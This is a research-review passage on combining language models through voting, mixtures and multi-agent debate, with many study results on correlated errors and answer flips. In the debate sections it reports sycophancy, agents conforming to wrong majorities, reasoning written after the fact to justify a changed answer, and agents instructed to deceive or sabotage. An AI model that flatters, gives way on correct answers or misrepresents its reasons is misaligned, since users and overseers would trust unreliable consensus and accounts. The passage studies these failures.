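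*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so together they were worth only 2.2 independent votes, and the first five alone were worth 2.0. The majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have scored about 94%. On two similar tests, the majority vote scored 77.7% and 88.7%, below the best single model's 84.2% and 91.2%.

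Changing the prompt or the temperature hardly affected the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46 and lowered the vote's accuracy to 69.2%. But the "correct" answer in these tests was the one that most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes rather than nine.

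Voting can still help when the effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels e-commerce data, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their average correlation of 0.36 made them worth only 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge.

The effective number is a poor guide to accuracy, partly because it doesn't account for how accurate the models are. It is also based on the assumption that all pairs of models have roughly the same correlation. Even when they do, pairwise correlations don't determine the outcome when three or more models vote. The following example has three models and eight questions with two options each.

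| | Errors mostly in pairs | Errors alone or all together |
|---|---|---|
| Questions missed by all three models | 0 | 1 |
| Missed by exactly two | 3 | 0 |
| Missed by exactly one | 0 | 3 |
| Missed by none | 5 | 4 |
| Accuracy of each model | 75% | 75% |
| Correlation between any two models | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of votes | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 62.5% | 87.5% |
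| Oracle ceiling | 100% | 87.5% |

In both columns, each model misses two questions and each pair of models shares one error, but the vote does worse than a single model in the left column and much better in the right one. The left column has the higher ceiling, which only helps if a judge can recognize the lone correct answer. It is therefore better to run the vote on the test questions than to predict its accuracy from correlations between the models' errors.

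### Models from different developers

Models are often chosen from different companies to make their errors more varied, but the benefit is uneven. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and a new family added more than a new prompt. In Kohli's main test, the corresponding correlations were about 0.44 and 0.39, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven companies left 1.9 effective votes, slightly fewer than the 2.1 expected from seven typical members of the panel, apparently because the best models failed on the same hard items.

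Even when the correlation does fall, shared errors may not. Rearranging the correlation formula above, Gorbett and colleagues write the share of false claims that two models both accept as

c = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both models accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. If the second model is replaced with one from another family and the correlation falls to 0.26, that rate falls to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 27% of false claims, the rate is 10.0%, slightly worse than with the original pair.

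Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read the models' judgments from their internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models were related.

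### Questions that every model misses

Suppose five models are each right on 80% of questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, their majority vote is right on 94.2% of the questions, by the same calculation as for the jury theorem.

If all five models fail together on one question in ten, each must get 88.9% of the other questions right (0.8/0.9) to remain 80% accurate overall. If their errors on those other questions are independent, the vote gets 98.8% of them right. Its accuracy across all questions is then 89.0% (0.9 × 0.988), down from 94.2% without the shared failures. Adding models brings this closer to 90% but never above it, because every model misses the same tenth of the questions.

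The average correlation in this example is 0.44, so the five models are equivalent to only 1.8 independent votes, but their combined vote is still 9 points more accurate than a single model. Three independent models with the same individual accuracy would do about as well, scoring 89.6%. Voting can therefore help a small group a lot, even though adding many more models helps little.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this kind of joint failure occurs. Chen calls the rate at which every model is wrong β, so the oracle ceiling is 1 − β. Unlike a vote, a debate can exceed this ceiling if the agents reach a correct answer that none of them gave at first, as Du and colleagues' agents did in arithmetic.

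| Test | Models | Questions | Best model | Oracle ceiling | Missed by every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science, multiple choice) | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

The 67 models came from 21 developers and included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail together on about 2% of the questions. They failed together on 17 of 330, or about 5%. The programming figure is based on only five problems, so it is much less certain.

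The perfect ceiling on GPQA depends on the multiple-choice format. Chen took 79 of the questions, removed the answer options and had a panel of five models grade the free-text answers. The best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%, and the share of questions that every model missed rose from zero to 12.7%. With four options and dozens of models, at least one is likely to pick the right letter by luck. A ceiling measured on multiple-choice questions is therefore too optimistic for a system that has to answer factual questions in its own words.

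A high ceiling is also hard to reach, because it requires picking a model that is right on each question. On an easier mixture of questions, at least one of 15 models was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the best single model. Chen trained a router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. On questions it had not seen in training, the router scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for always using the best model. When Chen asked GPT-5-mini to do the routing from a description of each model's strengths, it chose the same model for every question.

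*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (October 2026) shows these limits in a test of specialized knowledge. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the answers but voting cannot recover them.

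The 98.4% is weaker evidence than it appears. If fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions. A figure this high therefore doesn't show that one of the models knew the answer each time, although they were clearly not guessing. A few of the hardest questions were also unfair because they referred to documents the models had not received or to court rulings that came after their training.

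The vote was also handicapped by giving every model the same weight, including two that scored below 60%. It still scored almost 10 points above the models' average of 74.6% and beat eleven of the fifteen. A user who knows which model is best would do better with that model than with this vote, but for a user who doesn't know, the vote is a reasonable protection against choosing badly. A vote among only the four models above 85% would have been a better test of whether combining strong models helps.

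Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often pairs of them chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they take as a sign that capability matters more than the developer. But their measure includes agreement on correct answers, so two accurate models would look similar even if their errors were unrelated.

### Mixing models or resampling the best one

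A user who wants six answers to a question can ask six different models once each or ask the best model six times. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mixture-of-Agents, a method that follows the first approach. Several models, called proposers, answer independently. Each model in the next layer reads all their answers and writes an improved one, and a single aggregator writes the final answer after the last layer. The prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be biased or wrong.

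Mixture-of-Agents scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 using six open models and three layers, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. For each of the benchmark's 805 instructions, a judge based on GPT-4 compares the response with one written by GPT-4. The score reflects how often the judge prefers the new response, adjusted for length, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer false statements.

The Mixture-of-Agents study also compared the two approaches directly, using a single layer of proposers and an aggregator. Combining answers from six different models gave a score of 61.3%, and combining six answers from one model gave 56.7%. That model appears to have been Qwen1.5-110B, because the paper lists the same score for it in a comparison of proposers. WizardLM scored 63.8% in that comparison, higher than the mix. The paper's results therefore already suggested that resampling a better-chosen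 model could beat mixing different ones.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* with a method called Self-MoA, which samples one strong model several times and gives all its answers to an aggregator. Combining six answers from WizardLM scored 65.7%, while combining answers from the same six models scored 59.1%. On its own, WizardLM scored 53.1%, and the weakest of the six models scored 25.4%. Mixing models added variety but also brought in much worse answers.

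The next experiments used tests with correct answers and three small models, each the best at a different test. For each test, the table compares the best of 13 mixtures with six samples from the strongest model on that test. The aggregator was the same throughout.

| Test | Best single model | Best mixture | Best model resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, a corrected part of MMLU | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
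| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| MATH | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

Resampling scored higher each time, but on MMLU-Redux, the test closest to factual recall, the difference was about three questions out of 3,000. The result also depends on the user knowing which model is best for each kind of question. When Li and colleagues used one model for all three tests, resampling it averaged 59.7%, while the best mixture averaged 60.0%.

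Across about 70 combinations on each test, results tended to be better when the proposers' average accuracy was higher or their answers were more varied. Accuracy mattered more. On MMLU-Redux, an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 points, and the same increase in variety with a gain of 1.8. On CRUX, the gains were 4.5 and 1.4 points.

This explains why mixing works better when the models are about equally good. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both scored about 66% on MMLU-Redux. With Qwen as the aggregator, accuracy was 69.0% using six Qwen answers, 70.7% using three from each model, and 71.3% using six Llama answers. The last result still combines two models, since Qwen aggregates Llama's answers, although Li and colleagues count it in favor of resampling. In another test, they collected 30 answers from Qwen and then added answers from a second model.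 Adding Llama's answers raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding those of a model about 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

Chen found a similar pattern with newer models on MMLU-Pro. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member. Chen also restricted the pool to six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. Three different models from this smaller pool beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples from the same model. On MATH-500, the corresponding gain was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

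### A selection procedure

A combination can give its members different weights instead of equal votes, but the results are mixed. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a program to choose among three small models' answers, based on features such as the similarity of the answers and each model's stated confidence. The program beat the best single model by 4.6 points and a majority vote by 8.1, using about 3,200 questions with known answers for training and validation. In Kohli's main test, weighting each vote by the model's accuracy added only 0.2 points.

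Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that combining models using learned weights gave better probability estimates for prediction-market events than any of the 15 individual models. The study also shows how test questions can mislead, because some of the events happened before the models' training ended and the models could have read about the outcomes. Large commercial models appeared to be 35.8% better than small local ones on the full set of events, but 8.9% better on events that came after all the models' training.

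These results suggest the following procedure for a user with a set of candidate models and a particular kind of question:

1. **Collect a few hundred questions with verified answers.** They should resemble the questions the system will face and, as far as possible, not appear in the models' training text. If the system has to answer in its own words, the test should too. Kohli found that the effective number of votes settles after about 200 items, but small differences in accuracy need more. At 80% accuracy, 200 questions give a standard error of 2.8 points.

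2. **Divide the questions into two parts.** Use one part to choose the models and keep the other for the final comparison. With 15 candidates there are 455 possible groups of three, and the one that scores best on the first part will owe some of its lead to luck.

3. **Run every candidate, and take several samples from the best one.** Save the answers themselves, not just whether they were correct, because agreement on wrong answers is otherwise impossible to calculate. Check the questions that all the strong models miss for mistakes in the answer key.

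4. **Compare the best model with the oracle ceiling.** If the ceiling is only slightly higher, no vote or judge can add much, and a better model or access to sources is a better use of the budget. If it is much higher, there is room for improvement, but a vote may not achieve it.

5. **Remove models that are much weaker than the best.** No fixed cutoff follows from the studies. A gap of 5 points was already harmful in one of Li and colleagues' tests, while Chen got gains from a group that spanned 12 points. In a debate, weak models can also talk stronger ones out of correct answers.

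6. **Build the group one model at a time.** Start with the best model and add the one that contributes most to the answers already collected, even if another candidate has a higher score. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, do this by estimating how much each model's answers reduce the remaining uncertainty about the correct one. Their method beat the alternatives they tried on two sets of questions and one of film reviews, given the same number of model calls. A simpler version tests which addition most improves the vote, beginning with groups of three, since two models that disagree produce a tie.

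7. **Test the group on the questions set aside.** Compare it with the best model alone and with a vote among samples from that model at the same cost. Keep the mixture only if it beats both by more than chance would explain, and repeat the test when a provider replaces one of the models.

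## Keeping correct answers from being argued away

A weak model can do more harm in a debate than in a vote, because its arguments can lead a stronger model to abandon a correct answer. A **harmful flip** is an agent's change from a correct to an incorrect answer during a debate, and a **helpful flip** is the reverse. Counting both on questions with known answers shows whether debate corrects more mistakes than it causes.

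### How to log flips

For each agent and each revision, the log needs the agent's previous answer, its new answer, the correct answer, and the number of other agents that shared its previous answer. Suppose a share a of the answers is correct before a revision. If a share h of the correct answers become wrong and a share g of the wrong answers become right, accuracy changes by

g(1 − a) − ha

The more accurate agents are before a debate, the more correct answers they can lose and the fewer wrong ones they can fix. If agents start at 90% accuracy and debate turns 5% of their correct answers into wrong ones, this lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and they would have to correct 45% of their wrong answers to make up for it. At 50% accuracy, they would only have to correct 5%.

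The totals alone can mislead. In the invented log below, which covers one revision, three agents answer 100 questions with two options each. All three are right on 50 questions, two on 20, one on 10 and none on 20.

| Other agents with the same answer | Correct answers | Harmful flips | Wrong answers | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 150 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| One | 40 | 4 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
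| Neither | 10 | 6 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Total | 200 | 10 (5%) | 100 | 14 (14%) |

Helpful flips outnumber harmful ones, and accuracy rises from 66.7% to 68.0%. But these agents respond only to how many others agree with them. An isolated agent changes its answer 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and an agent with one supporter does so 10% of the time. This is **conformity**, which means changing an answer because others hold a different one, not because their argument is better. Helpful flips are more common here only because the majority was right on 20 of the 30 disputed questions, and a plain vote would already have got those 20 right. A vote taken after this debate can gain at most two questions and can lose up to four.

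It is therefore better to compare agents whose answers have equal support from other agents. If agents with no support change wrong answers more often than right ones, they are responding to something besides the number of agents that disagree with them.

### Ten groups of three agents

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in all ten possible groups of three. The agents revised their answers twice, with a prompt close to Du and colleagues' long version. The researchers ran each test on 100 random questions and repeated it with five random seeds. One test, CommonsenseQA, asks multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, such as what reputation a product gets if it doesn't last.

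Working alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8% on CommonsenseQA, 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K. Llama scored 57.0%, 55.6% and 76.4%, and Mistral scored 41.6%, 34.0% and 34.2%. The table shows the majority vote's accuracy before and after debate.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
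| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
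| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA in all ten groups and on MMLU in seven, by as much as 12 points on MMLU for the group of one Llama and two Mistrals. It raised accuracy on GSM8K in six groups. The average change was −3.4 points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU, and +0.3 on GSM8K, where agents can check one another's calculations. Many of the changes could be due to chance, since the standard errors reach 3.9 points. The ten groups also reuse the same three models, so their results are not independent.

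A weak member made the losses larger. Three Llamas lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points, while two Llamas and a Mistral lost between 6.8 and 8.2. Most of the groups that gained had started far below their best member's score. One GPT and two Llamas rose from 65.0% to 68.0% on MMLU, but GPT alone scored 82.6%. The largest gain was 5.6 points on MMLU, for one GPT, one Llama and one Mistral, but that group started from a strangely low 57.8%. One GPT and two Mistrals started at 65.8%, although Mistral is weaker than Llama. The rule for breaking ties when all three agents disagree probably explains the low start, so some of the gain may come from having fewer ties to break.

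The flip counts agree with these results. Most agents with a wrong answer stayed wrong, and harmful flips (right to wrong) outnumbered helpful ones (wrong to right). Some agents that had kept a correct answer in the first revision gave it up in the second. Harmful flips were most common when no other agent shared the correct answer and became rarer as more agents shared it. That pattern alone doesn't prove conformity, because a sensible agent would also doubt an answer that nobody shares. Wynn and colleagues broke down only the harmful flips by how many other agents agreed, so their results don't show whether isolated agents abandoned wrong answers more readily than right ones.

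Debate can lower accuracy even when the agents are given the correct answer. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models marked solutions as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer in the prompt. Three agents gave verdicts, then criticized and revised them for up to five rounds. A single Qwen3-4B judge was right 87.8% of the time, while a debate among three copies of it was right 87.0% of the time. With Phi-4-mini, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.9%. The best debate between different models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a one-word verdict gives agents little to discuss, so an agent that was right may adopt another's confident wrong verdict.

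### Changes that happen without any debate

An agent may also change its answer simply because it is asked the question again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On 1,040 questions where the agents disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions, giving 5,200 cases per condition. In one condition the agent saw nothing from the others, in another it saw only their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

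The agents changed their answer in 37.0% of cases when they saw nothing from the other agents, 46.9% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the others' reasoning. Someone reading a log without the first condition would have attributed all of these changes to the debate.

This base rate depends heavily on the model and the prompt. On MMLU-Pro it was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. In another test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A control run should therefore use the debate prompt with only the other agents' replies removed.

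In 3,277 cases, the agent kept its answer when it saw nothing from the other agents. When it saw only their answers, without any reasoning, it switched to one of them in 960 of these cases (29.3%). Of those switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The agent thus lost 20% of the 1,466 correct answers and fixed 19% of the 1,811 wrong ones. In 891 of the cases where the agent was wrong, no other agent had the right answer. Where at least one did, the agent corrected its answer 38% of the time.

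After Hao and colleagues adjusted for the number of agents that supported the original answer, as recommended above, the rates were 33.1% for helpful flips and 24.4% for harmful ones. GPT-4o agents therefore did somewhat better than if they had blindly followed the others, even though they had read no arguments. They may have recognized correct answers that they had failed to produce.

Reading the arguments led to slightly more harmful switches than helpful ones. In 487 further cases, the agent kept its answer after seeing the bare answers but switched after reading the reasoning. Of these switches, 146 were helpful, 166 were harmful and 175 led from one wrong answer to another.

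Debate did not make the group's vote more accurate than having the agents reconsider alone. The vote on their first answers was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions. This rose to 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone, and was also 77.35% after a debate with full reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, the debate corrected 107 wrong group answers but made 107 right ones wrong.

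Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, made a similar comparison over several rounds with three small open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). Three copies of a model either debated or reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Debate beat a vote on the first answers by 1.2 points with Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points with Llama, though the Llama gain is uncertain. Debate also used several times as many model calls as the vote.

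Debate also produced more **wrong consensus**, in which all or most agents agree on a false answer. The share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after reconsidering alone. These errors are especially harmful because users are likely to take unanimity as a sign of reliability. After twelve rounds, by the formula used earlier for correlated errors, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had reconsidered alone.

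### Numbers and agreeableness

Harmful flips can have several causes, which call for different remedies. The simplest is pressure from the majority. According to Wynn and colleagues, Estornell and Liu (2024) found a "tyranny of the majority" in debates, meaning that when most agents give the same answer, the others tend to adopt it whether or not it is correct. The majority also tended to prevail in Batra and colleagues' debates, where groups that had split two to one and then became unanimous settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

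Hao and colleagues tested how the number of correct answers an agent sees affects its own answer by controlling what it was shown from four other agents. When none of the four was right, the agent ended with the right answer in 5.6% of cases. This rose to 14.0% with one right answer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone correct agent is therefore unlikely to persuade the others, although this is the situation in which a debate could improve on a vote.

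Another possible cause is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whoever it is talking to. According to Wynn and colleagues, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* that agents disagree less as a debate goes on, and that this decline correlates with lower accuracy. Sycophancy could explain the correlation, but so could simple conformity. Qian lists Kasprova and colleagues (2026) among the studies of how sycophancy spreads between agents.

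Telling agents to care only about the truth didn't significantly reduce harmful flips in an experiment by Wynn and colleagues, and in many cases there were more of them. The researchers told their agents that they would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that their goal was to maximize the total. They took the idea from surveys in which small payments for correct answers made people's replies less partisan. A likely reason the instruction didn't help is that agents don't give way only to be agreeable. An agent that wants to be right may still conclude that two others who disagree with it know better.

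The text that agents write is a poor guide to why they changed their answers. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the other replies, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that changed their answer in a debate, this forced answer already matched the later one in 65% of cases with Qwen, 52% with Llama and 49% with Gemma. When agents changed their answer without seeing others' replies, the figures were 22%, 35% and 13%. So in about half or more of the changes in debate, the agent had already settled on the new answer before it wrote its argument. When an agent seems to reason its way to a new answer in a transcript, the reasoning may therefore be a justification written afterward.

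### Confident and detailed falsehoods

A wrong answer can also win because of how an agent presents it. Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested this in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One agent explained the correct answer in a neutral tone, another argued for a false answer with confidence and emotion, and a judge running on the same model chose between them. One question was which founding club of the Spanish football league plays in white and black and has a name beginning with "Real". The neutral agent explained that it was Real Unión, while the other enthusiastically defended Real Madrid.

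The five open models tested had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Their judges chose the false answer on some questions, often with high confidence. To count confident mistakes more heavily, Agarwal and Khanna divide the judge's total confidence on the questions it got wrong by its total confidence on all questions. Suppose a judge errs on three questions out of ten, with a confidence of 0.9 on those three and 0.5 on the other seven. Its plain error rate is 30%, but its weighted rate is 2.7/(2.7 + 3.5), or 44%. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when both agents were limited to 90 to 120 words, and for several it rose again with longer replies.

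The experiment shows that judges can side with a false answer written in an emotional style, but it doesn't show how much the style contributes, because every false answer was emotional and every true one was neutral. Some judges may also have held the misconception before they read either side.

Hao and colleagues had a single agent present the same false answer in one of four ways. The table shows how often the model that read the answer adopted it.

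| Presentation of the false answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With general text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible but false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A plausible false argument misled each of the three models more often than any other message did. Simply claiming to be correct barely changed how often GPT-4o was misled but added 14 points to Qwen3-Plus's rate. Empty text that looked like reasoning misled GPT-4o more often and DeepSeek less often. These rates are far higher than in an ordinary debate because the researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. That choice also makes the other two models look more resistant. The false arguments were longer than the other messages,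 so length may account for some of their effect.

### Failure to follow the best member

A group can also lose a correct answer by compromising, even if no single agent is talked out of it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four models discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one task, each team ranked 15 items by their usefulness to survivors of a yacht fire, and one agent received the US Coast Guard's reasoning about each item. The team's ranking was worse than this agent's own, even when the prompt named it as the expert and the researchers had tuned the wording to make the others defer to it. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

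The researchers also tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 problems from each of five benchmarks, including SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured the loss as a share of the expert's score, so a team that scores 60% when its expert scores 80% has lost 25%. The losses ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%. On the benchmarks, the expert is whichever model does best on each problem, so this standard may be closer to the oracle ceiling than to the accuracy of any single model. A team could therefore fall well short of it and still beat its best member overall.

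In the transcripts, agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams. Deceptive agents can mislead a group, but compromising also limited the damage from a member instructed to sabotage the team.

Agents take some account of who is likely to be right. Batra and colleagues described the author of a message as having either a strong or a poor record on similar questions. The strong record typically multiplied the odds that an agent preferred the author's answer to its own by 1.8 with Qwen, 2.4 with Llama and 6.7 with Gemma. Calling the author a tenured professor instead of an ordinary member of the public multiplied the odds by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2 for the same models. A professor with a poor record had less influence than an author with no description. Batra and colleagues also cite a finding by Kasprova and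 colleagues that explicit reliability rankings can redirect influence among agents.

A user who has measured each model's accuracy could include the results in the prompt. But this information alone may not be enough, because the teams that did worse than their expert also knew who the expert was.

### Debates with more corrections than harm

Harmful flips don't always outnumber helpful ones. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, debate 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered and the other looked for flaws. If they disagreed, the debate continued for up to four turns in total.

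In one question, talented students and hard-working students are both more likely to get into elite institutions. Among those admitted, talent and hard work have a correlation of −0.66, and the task was to determine whether talent affects hard work. DeepSeek initially answered yes because of the correlation. Qwen responded that the correlation comes from looking only at admitted students, since those with less talent must have worked harder to get in. DeepSeek then changed its answer to no, which was correct.

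When the models disagreed, the debate corrected wrong first answers far more often than it changed right ones to wrong. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek. Both models finished above the stronger model's initial accuracy, so the gain didn't come only from the weaker model adopting the stronger one's answers. On the hardest questions, which ask what would have happened under different circumstances, Qwen gained 8.8 points and DeepSeek 12.1.

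These questions suit debate because an agent can check each step, as in arithmetic. The models also came from different developers, although the DeepSeek version started from an older Qwen model. The study didn't include a control in which each model reconsidered alone, or a vote using the same amount of compute, so some of the gain could come from the extra reasoning.

Qian found even less evidence of agents giving way in debates among recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Agents discussed 50 opinion questions, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. At the end, they still chose their original option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Their language, however, changed with their instructions. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with only 10% to 19% when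 told to challenge each position.

This doesn't show that newer models would defend a correct fact, since the questions had no correct answers. Many agents also had little reason to change their answers, because 65% to 92% of replies expressed strong agreement with the other agent when there was no instruction about tone. The probabilities that two open models gave their own options hardly moved even after an objection, which is better evidence of firmness. But a model that never changes its answer also can't correct a wrong one.

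### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Stating confidence.** Stating confidence helps only if agents are more confident when they are right. Vamosi and Forkert's models were about equally confident in their right and wrong first answers, yet each was more likely to give way to a more confident opponent. Their instructions told them to be confident, which may have made this worse. In the earlier studies, showing confidence made little difference until Zhu and colleagues trained models to report it accurately.

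A program could instead use the probabilities that a model gives its own tokens. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested these in debates about essay scores. One copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a score, another criticized the argument, and GPT-5-mini rated the quality of their reasoning. The correlation between token probabilities and these ratings averaged 0.34 for the advocate and 0.18 for the critic. Both figures are optimistic, because the researchers tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the best.

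The probabilities were better at detecting serious failures such as invented evidence. Given one reply with such a failure and one without, they would rank the two correctly about 80% of the time for the advocate and 63% for the critic, compared with 50% by chance. They were thus least reliable for the agent whose objections could flip an answer. Keramati and colleagues did not test factual questions.

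An agent gives more weight to text that the prompt labels as its own. When Batra and colleagues put this label on another agent's reply, the odds that the agent preferred that reply's answer rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the reply within the prompt had almost no effect. Removing the labels should therefore make an agent less likely to keep its previous answer, which would probably increase both changes from wrong to right and changes from right to wrong. Removing them makes most sense for agents that change their answers too rarely.

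Hiding the vote count does little if agents still read every reply, because they can count the votes themselves. Removing the final answers but leaving the reasoning doesn't stop agents from influencing each other either. With Qwen, seeing only the answers multiplied the odds of preferring another agent's answer by 1.8, while seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by 3.7.

**Controlling who reads whom.** In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that filters based on confidence can make conformity worse because they pass on confident errors. Their system, DEAR, measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are after each round. A small trained program then decides which replies each agent will read, and another adjusts the randomness of that agent's next answer. Both programs learn from whether the group's final answer is correct. Wu and colleagues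 report higher accuracy with fewer tokens on mathematics and question-answering tasks. The approach needs training questions with known answers. It also needs testing on each new kind of question, because similarity between replies does not directly show that they are correct.

Hao and colleagues tested a prompt that encourages agents to think independently. They first used it only on agents that had the right answer and were likely to abandon it. Harmful flips fell by 13.6 points and accuracy rose by 14.6 points, but choosing these agents required the answer key.

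Hao and colleagues then chose agents using only information that a real system would have, and gave the prompt to the 20% most likely to switch. In this group, harmful flips fell by 1.4 points and helpful flips by 2.1. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points, with an uncertainty range from −3.5 to +2.0. The program predicted fairly well which agents would switch but was much worse at predicting which switches would do harm. They conclude that a useful remedy needs a way to check which answers are right.

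**Limiting the rounds** gives agents fewer chances to abandon a correct answer and uses less compute. In Wynn and colleagues' debates, agents were still switching from correct to incorrect answers in the second revision. In Batra and colleagues' longest debates, 94% to 99% of the groups that started with a disagreement were unanimous by round twelve, compared with about 36% of the groups whose agents reconsidered alone.

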